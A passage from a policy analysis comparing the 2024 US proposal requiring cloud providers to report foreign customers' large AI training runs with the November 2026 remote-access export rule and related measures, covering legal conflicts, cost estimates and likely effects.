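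BSA proposed that customers report themselves and that providers only check that they had done so. This would also have removed most of the legal problem, because the Act does not stop customers from disclosing their own information.

CDT preferred that investigators use existing powers, such as subpoenas in criminal cases and national security letters in terrorism and espionage cases. These powers work well once investigators suspect somebody, but they are little use for finding out that an unknown company has rented 100,000 chips, which was the purpose of the proposed report. They would have suited the second stage better, when BIS would ask more about a customer it already knew about.

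The Act lets a company share customer records with anyone except the government, as long as the records do not reveal the content of communications. A reseller in Jakarta could therefore send its report to the American provider without breaking the Act, but the provider would probably break it by passing the report on to Commerce.

SIIA also argued that continuously logging customers' IP addresses without a court order would violate a separate law on pen registers, which are devices that record whom a person communicates with. This objection is less persuasive because that law has exceptions for operating a service and for users who consent, and cloud companies already keep login records for security and billing.

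BIS's proposal did not mention the Stored Communications Act. It said the draft did not conflict with any federal rules, but that did not cover the Act, which is a statute. Unless BIS resolved the conflict, a provider that knew of a covered transaction would have faced IEEPA penalties if it did not report it and a possible lawsuit from its customer if it reported it. This was the strongest legal objection, and BIS would have had to answer it before finalising section 7.308.

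### European law and the safety of the reports

Several commenters thought the draft would conflict with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and delete it once they no longer do. CDT objected especially to the requirement that providers keep foreign customers' identity records for two years after an account closed, even if no one suspected the customer of wrongdoing.

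Again, this objection applies less to the AI reports. The GDPR protects data about people, so it does not cover a company's chip count or the number of operations in its training run. It would cover the names of the company's owners, its administrators' contact details and probably their login records. BIS could have removed much of the conflict by first asking only for the company's details and one business contact, and requesting the rest when it had a reason.

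Even if each report were lawful, the reporting duty could have endangered the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which covers transfers of personal data to the United States. European courts struck down its predecessors, partly because of American surveillance. The framework depends on the European Commission's July 2023 finding that American protections were adequate. SIIA and Voci both warned that new government access to Europeans' data could put that finding in doubt. SIIA thought the AI reports added to the risk because they would bypass limits in the Stored Communications Act.

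The criticism has some force as a point about precedent, since European officials could reasonably ask what other records Washington might demand without a subpoena. A few dozen reports on companies seem unlikely to bring down a transatlantic agreement by themselves, though. Commerce replied briefly that the information was either unprotected or fell within "relevant exemptions", which it did not name. It was responding to comments from 2021, two years before anyone had proposed the AI reports.

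The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) and other comments warned of the danger to journalists, dissidents and civil society groups. This is a serious objection to collecting identity records from every foreign customer, because some have good reasons to hide from their own governments. It hardly applies to section 7.308, because dissidents do not rent clusters costing tens of millions of dollars.

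The AI reports would have created a different security risk. Together, they would have shown when foreign companies were training their most advanced models, who could download the weights and what thefts the companies had already suffered, which would have been very useful to spies. NetChoice warned that reporting could itself create security risks, and elsewhere in its comment discussed the 2023 hack of government data held by Microsoft. BIS could have reduced the risk by leaving the security questions out of the first report.

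### What a report would cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that a provider would need 20 minutes on average to report a training run, which would cost about $39 at the $118 an hour it assumed for an operations manager. It estimated the same time for checking and recording the identity of an ordinary customer.

The estimate of twenty minutes might be right for the short report that BIS described in its introduction, but it is not credible for the much longer one in section 7.308, which depends on the customer's answers. Given the penalties, a lawyer would also want to read the report.

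Elsewhere in the draft, BIS allowed much more time. It estimated that processing reports would cost the industry between $25,525 and $15,155,250 a year:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies potentially affected | 25 | 1,837 |
| Share that would process reports | 25% | 75% |
| Manager's time per company | 8 hours | 40 hours |
| Lawyer's time per company | 20 hours | 40 hours |
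| Cost per company | $4,084 | $11,000 |
| Total per year | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |

The high total is nearly 600 times the low one, mainly because it assumes many more companies. BIS reached 1,837 by adding every telecommunications reseller in the country to its list of 25 cloud providers, though it acknowledged that most of the resellers would probably not be affected. The range also covers both the AI reports and paperwork on foreign resellers' identity checks. BIS estimated how many companies would process either kind from its guess that about half of providers had a foreign reseller, which is not evidence of how many had a customer training a large model. The cost of section 7.308 alone cannot be calculated from these figures.

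If one report took 20 hours of a manager's time and 20 hours of a lawyer's, 120 times as long as BIS expected, it would cost roughly $5,500 at BIS's rates. That is about 0.01 per cent of a $50 million contract. Even if the provider also had to renegotiate the contract, as SIIA feared, the paperwork would be a minor expense on a deal of that size.

SIIA estimated that the identity checks alone would cost $2.5 billion a year, far more than BIS's estimate of at most $171.7 million a year for the entire draft. American banks had spent 5.2 per cent of their revenue on customer checks in 2019, and SIIA applied that share to the cloud industry's revenue of $48.6 billion. This assumed that cloud companies would have to do as much as banks.

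BIS also made an arithmetic mistake in its estimate of the government's costs. It assumed 500 notifications, with two officials each spending ten hours on every notification at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000, but BIS printed $409,200. The printed total would be correct for four hours per official instead of ten, or for 200 notifications instead of 500. BIS may have changed one of the numbers late in drafting without updating the total.

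The mistake hardly affects the case for or against the rule, because $1 million is a small sum for a federal programme. The ten hours matter more, because they might be enough to check a form but not to investigate an unfamiliar foreign company and judge what its model could do. To make serious use of the AI reports, Commerce would have needed more staff time for each one, and probably people with technical training.

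### Customers who might leave

Losing business would have cost cloud companies much more than reporting. A single lost contract worth $50 million would be more than three times BIS's highest estimate of what the whole industry would spend each year processing reports.

Many commenters predicted such losses, but often because of parts of the draft other than the AI reports. BSA thought customers might go elsewhere if they had to wait for identity checks or if providers faced criminal penalties. CDT blamed the long retention of personal data. SIIA made the prediction about the AI reports specifically, as did Feldgoise and Dohmen. None of these four sources offered a survey of customers, an example of a lost contract or an estimate of the amount at stake.

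The Commerce Department had no better evidence for its position. Companies had warned in 2021 that some restrictions would send customers abroad, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security replied only that it had tried to minimise costs. The bureau assumed that foreign resellers would comply with the rules, and its cost estimates don't include lost sales.

Without data, one can only ask who would have a reason to leave. An honest company might be willing to give the US government its address but object to disclosing its training methods or a past theft of its code, especially if the government was close to its competitors. In early 2024, such a company would have had few other places to find 100,000 advanced chips on one site. It has more options now, and a developer that can use a smaller cluster has even more. The objection is therefore stronger than it was in 2024, though the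 cost of moving large amounts of data and rewriting software would keep some customers from leaving.

A company building a hacking tool would have a much stronger reason to leave American cloud providers. Its departure would be a partial success if BIS wanted to keep attackers off American computers. But if BIS wanted to know who was training dangerous models, the reporting duty would have driven the customers it most wanted to hear about to companies that American officials might find harder to question.

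BSA proposed an international system in which developers would report to their own governments, which would then share the information. Developers would no longer gain an advantage by moving between participating countries, and allies would avoid the embarrassment of having their companies report to the US government. The system would do little about developers whose own governments were the concern, and negotiating it could take years. During the negotiations, Commerce could have required a shorter report, which would have given honest customers less reason to leave.

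### What officials could do with a report

Under section 7.308, a customer could start training a large model before the provider had filed a report, so NetChoice's comparison of the draft to "a de facto approval process" is wrong about that section. The opposite objection is more interesting. If the government could not stop a training run, it is unclear why it wanted to know about it.

Feldgoise and Dohmen thought the reason for the identity checks was clear enough, but that BIS had not properly explained why it wanted to monitor the training of AI models rather than their use. A model does no damage until somebody runs it, and criminals can run existing models. Feldgoise and Dohmen cited a report that cybercriminals had used Llama 2, which Meta had released publicly. They suggested that BIS might do better to look for dangerous models running on cloud computers, if the technology allowed.

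Monitoring how models are used would be more intrusive than requiring reports on training, and it would lose the early warning those reports could give. BIS could have made this argument but mostly left it implicit.

Suppose a provider reports that an unknown company in Cyprus has rented 105,000 H100s. BIS asks who will receive the model, and intelligence officials find that the money came from a front company for a hacking group. The FBI could then investigate and seek a subpoena or warrant for more records. The Treasury could freeze the company's assets if it had evidence of involvement in cyberattacks. The provider, once warned, might cancel the contract. These steps all rely on powers outside section 7.308, but without the report, the government and the provider might not have known to use them.

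The draft's own power to block customers involved in cyberattacks would have been too slow, because the Cypriot company's cluster could pass 10^26 operations in about a month. BIS was inconsistent about the timing. It wrote in the introduction that a restriction would take effect 30 days after publication, but under section 7.307 providers would not have had to act for 180 days.

Most reports would not have led to this, because most customers would have been ordinary businesses. Together, though, the reports would have shown the government which foreign developers depended on American computers, how much computing they used and how quickly that was changing. Officials deciding whether to restrict remote access to advanced chips would have had better information than press reports and company announcements. The reports would still have left out computing rented from foreign cloud companies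 that used their own machines.

SIIA warned that irrelevant reports could overwhelm BIS. That might have happened if providers had reported every foreign customer training any model, but not with a threshold as high as 10^26 operations. Missing reports would have been harder to deal with because BIS would have had nothing to review. The Center for AI Policy noticed a similar weakness in the identity checks, where BIS would mostly have reviewed companies' written procedures. It suggested that providers submit a small random sample of real cases each year to show how they had applied those procedures. BIS could have adapted this idea to section 7.308 by asking each provider why it had not filed reports on a few of its largest foreign rentals.

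## How the remote-access rule of November 2026 differs

The reporting duty never took effect, but Commerce has since restricted some of the same rentals. Under the remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, a supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that the chips will give a Chinese company large-scale computing from a data centre abroad. The requirement depends on who the customer is and how much computing it can use, and hardly at all on whether it is training a model or whether that model could help with cyberattacks.

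### What section 744.24 requires

Section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence to export advanced AI chips and servers, move them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within one. The requirement applies if a company has "knowledge", in the broad export-control sense, that the equipment will be used in a data centre providing a significant amount of computing to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. That group consists of the more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will consider each application on its merits.

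The rule applies according to where the customer is headquartered, regardless of where the data centre is. Advanced chips already needed a licence to go to China, and the new requirement is aimed at data centres in places like Malaysia that serve Chinese customers over the internet. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead described the rule as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

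The requirement still applies after the chips are first sold. Suppose a data centre in Osaka buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers, which requires no licence under section 744.24. A year later it agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. The data centre's owner or operator must get a licence for that change of use. According to Morrison Foerster, this is true even if whoever has the chips took no part in the original export, so buying them second-hand would not avoid the requirement. Building them into a foreign-made server would not avoid it either. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain a small share of American parts, but BIS allows no such exemption here.

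Data centres that were already providing this much computing to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions". BIS's phrase leaves it unclear whether continuing without a licence would itself be a violation or only make it harder to buy more chips. Public comments are due by 19 January 2027, so operators may have to prepare their applications before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

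BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users. ByteDance could presumably keep using a large overseas cluster to recommend TikTok videos. But the same chips can train a language model, so the operator would need a way to tell which one its customer was doing. Without the exemption, a rule based on rented capacity would mostly avoid that problem.

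### Twelve million units of computing

BIS set the limit at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so its TPP is the same. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s. The interim threshold in Biden's order equals a cluster of about 101,000 H100s, roughly 130 times as many.

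When a chip's score varies with numerical precision, the export rules use the highest score. Nvidia's Rubin scores 64,000 with 16-bit numbers and 140,000 with 8-bit numbers, so 86 Rubin chips exceed the limit. One of Nvidia's racks holds 72. Using the highest score also avoids the interim threshold's uncertainty over precision.

TPP measures how fast the chips could work, regardless of how long the customer keeps them, so a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend is over the limit, while one that rents 700 for five years is under it. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, those chips would now need only about 18 days to match a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023. At the slower rate that Patel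 and Han's figures imply, they would need about 19 months. The limit therefore rules out the largest training runs, but a capable developer could still do useful work beneath it.

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 300 H100s at each of three sites, the total is 900 and the operator needs a licence, unless the sites are independent. A customer could rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies without any company exceeding the limit. Connecting those sites for one training run would be slow and might make them linked, but running copies of a finished model on them would be easy.

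It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. BIS's explanation refers to computing provided to "an entity", but Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". If a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms, it exceeds the limit only under the second wording. A careful operator would count all 800 chips. Morrison Foerster recommends that the industry comment on both the limit and the method of aggregation.

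### Data centres inside the United States

BIS was inconsistent about whether the rule covers American data centres. In its summary, it refers to "overseas data centers", but in its fuller explanation it refers to "data centers, wherever located", which on an ordinary reading would include those in the United States.

The narrower reading is probably right, because the rule applies only when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it in-country. The export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a *foreign* country. A chip that an American cloud company installs in Virginia and rents to ByteDance does not leave the United States, so none of the three has happened. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release, likewise gives the purpose as stopping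 circumvention through data centres "in third countries". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The law firm thinks the new rule narrows that position considerably but doesn't entirely overturn it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm SemiAnalysis's work, overstates the rule when it says the rule treats remote access as an export. BIS still regulates the movement and use of the chip, and a licence is needed because of the remote customer.

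One sentence in BIS's explanation applies the 90-day requirement for existing services to "any data center", without specifying a location, which could worry an American operator. But the threatened penalty is future export restrictions, which would have little effect on a data centre that receives its chips in the United States.

If this reading is correct, Oracle's reported rental of American servers to ByteDance would still need no licence under section 744.24, even with 100,000 chips. This makes some sense, because American officials can subpoena an American data centre or order it to cut off a customer. But they first have to know about the customer, and the 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to tell them.

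### The two designs compared

| | 2024 proposal | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Report within 15 days | Licence before supplying the chips or changing their use |
| Customers | All foreign persons | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
| Trigger | Training a covered model; under the interim threshold, more than 10^26 operations on a cluster equal to about 101,000 H100s | Access to more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, for almost any purpose |
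| Responsible party | American cloud providers, with reports from their foreign resellers | Chip exporters and data centre owners or operators of any nationality |
| Location of the computers | Anywhere, including the United States | Probably only outside the United States |
| Legal basis | Emergency powers (IEEPA) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |

The two rules would often cover different deals. For example, ByteDance plans to use Nvidia servers through Aolani Cloud. If Aolani is a Singaporean company with its own machines, it would have owed no report under the 2024 proposal but now needs a licence, because the new obligation applies to the chips regardless of the operator's nationality. The fictional Fjellbekk AI, training a very large model in an American data centre, would have appeared in a report under the 2024 proposal, but the new rule does not cover it because its headquarters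 are in Norway.

The headquarters test is also harder to avoid than the 2024 definitions. A Chinese group's Californian subsidiary might have escaped the reporting duty, but section 744.24 covers it because its ultimate parent is Chinese. A data centre in Malaysia would therefore need a licence to rent it 800 H100s.

BIS expects chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Much of the work that the 2024 draft would have given to American cloud companies therefore now falls, in a different form, on companies around the world. A January 2026 BIS rule on licensing some chip sales to China and Macau had already required the buyer to have "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

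Unlike the 2024 proposal, the new rule lets BIS stop a deal by refusing a licence, or allow it with conditions. It also places a much greater burden on honest companies. Under the proposal, a Chinese hospital group could have started renting 1,000 H100s in Johor immediately, without anyone having to report it, whereas the new rule makes the data centre wait for a licence decision first.

The new rule also has a firmer legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act is permanent legislation, so the rule does not depend on a declared emergency over hacking. The Act also largely exempts export controls from the usual requirement to seek public comment first. BIS put the limit in the regulation itself, which avoids the dispute over whether an interpretive rule can set a binding number. The Stored Communications Act might still make it harder for an American cloud company to name its customer in a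 licence application. But a customer that wants the service has a good reason to consent, whereas under the 2024 proposal it would have had no such reason because the only result was a report.

The remote-access rule, though, is a poor replacement as a source of information. BIS will learn only about rentals for which somebody applies for a licence, not about developers from Europe, India or the Gulf, however large their models, or Chinese companies that use American data centres. A hacking group with a front company in Panama could rent 105,000 H100s without triggering a licence requirement under section 744.24 or a report, unless the data centre discovered a parent company in a covered country.

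### The AI Diffusion Rule

Between these two attempts, the Biden administration tried to control finished models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in Biden's last week in office. Most of it concerned chips. It would have required a licence to send them almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and for data centre operators that met security requirements.

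It affected cloud training through a new control on model weights. A foreign company could train a model on rented American computers, but sending the weights abroad would be an export. This needed a licence if the model had taken at least 10^26 operations to train, its developer had not published the weights, and the recipient was outside a group of approved countries.

This approach would have applied inside the United States, where the remote-access rule probably does not. The customer would have needed a licence only after it had its finished model, much later than the 2024 proposal would have required a report.

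Companies would generally have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. BIS abandoned it that month and formally rescinded it in November 2026, which ended the control on weights. A Chinese developer that trains a model in Virginia can now usually send the weights to Beijing without a licence, unless other controls apply, such as those on military intelligence and weapons uses.

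### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let Commerce control remote access to a chip as well as its shipment. BIS could then require a licence without an export or transfer, such as when a Chinese company uses computers in Virginia. The bill doesn't dictate how Commerce would use this power, so Commerce would need another regulation to set a threshold or decide which customers needed a licence.

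The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. On 4 December, the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it among the legislation "on the way". If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will have to start again.

### The government's case and the first criticism

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the old ones. The United States already required a licence to ship advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to its offices elsewhere. It made little sense to forbid ByteDance to buy a cluster in Malaysia but let it rent the same cluster from another company there. BIS argues that computing on this scale can train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and sabotage, the theft of algorithms,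 and disinformation.

The argument from consistency is strong, but the argument from danger is harder to assess at 760 H100s because many customers at that scale will be ordinary businesses. BIS could reply that it reviews each application individually and can approve the harmless ones, though whether that works depends on how quickly it decides.

The second part of the rule is aimed at smuggling. Chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless they are for a company with American headquarters or an American parent. The exemption requires monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). It covers only the requirement for those five countries, so an American cloud company in Johor would still need a licence to rent a large cluster to a Chinese customer. Nanos and colleagues estimate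 that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If they are right, there is good reason to check shipments to countries where diversion is common, but their estimate provides little evidence about legal rentals.

Some of the early criticism concerns how the government made the rule. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This is not an objection to the policy itself, but BIS officials will have to interpret and enforce a text that other people drafted. That may be difficult, because the text gives conflicting descriptions of which data centres it covers.

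Commerce also put the rule into force before hearing from the public. Johnson noted that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. The usual defence, that advance notice would have let Chinese companies rush to sign contracts, is weaker here because The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had already reported that the rule was coming.

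Morrison Foerster raised a more technical objection, that some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access are "contestable". Operators who relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 have a lot at stake in that dispute. Singapore's government has been more cautious. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reported that two of its ministries told companies they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, and said they were asking affected businesses about the effects.

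Those effects may be large. AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Two weeks is too soon to tell how much of the delayed business will be lost. A licence requirement will probably deter more customers than a reporting requirement would.

SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them overseas, the reverse of the arrangement Caijing described earlier in 2026. This is plausible because it is much easier to spread a finished model across many small, unconnected data centres, each below the limit, than to split up a training run. American officials would then make large training runs harder for Chinese companies, but the remaining runs would be in China, where no American cloud provider could report them.
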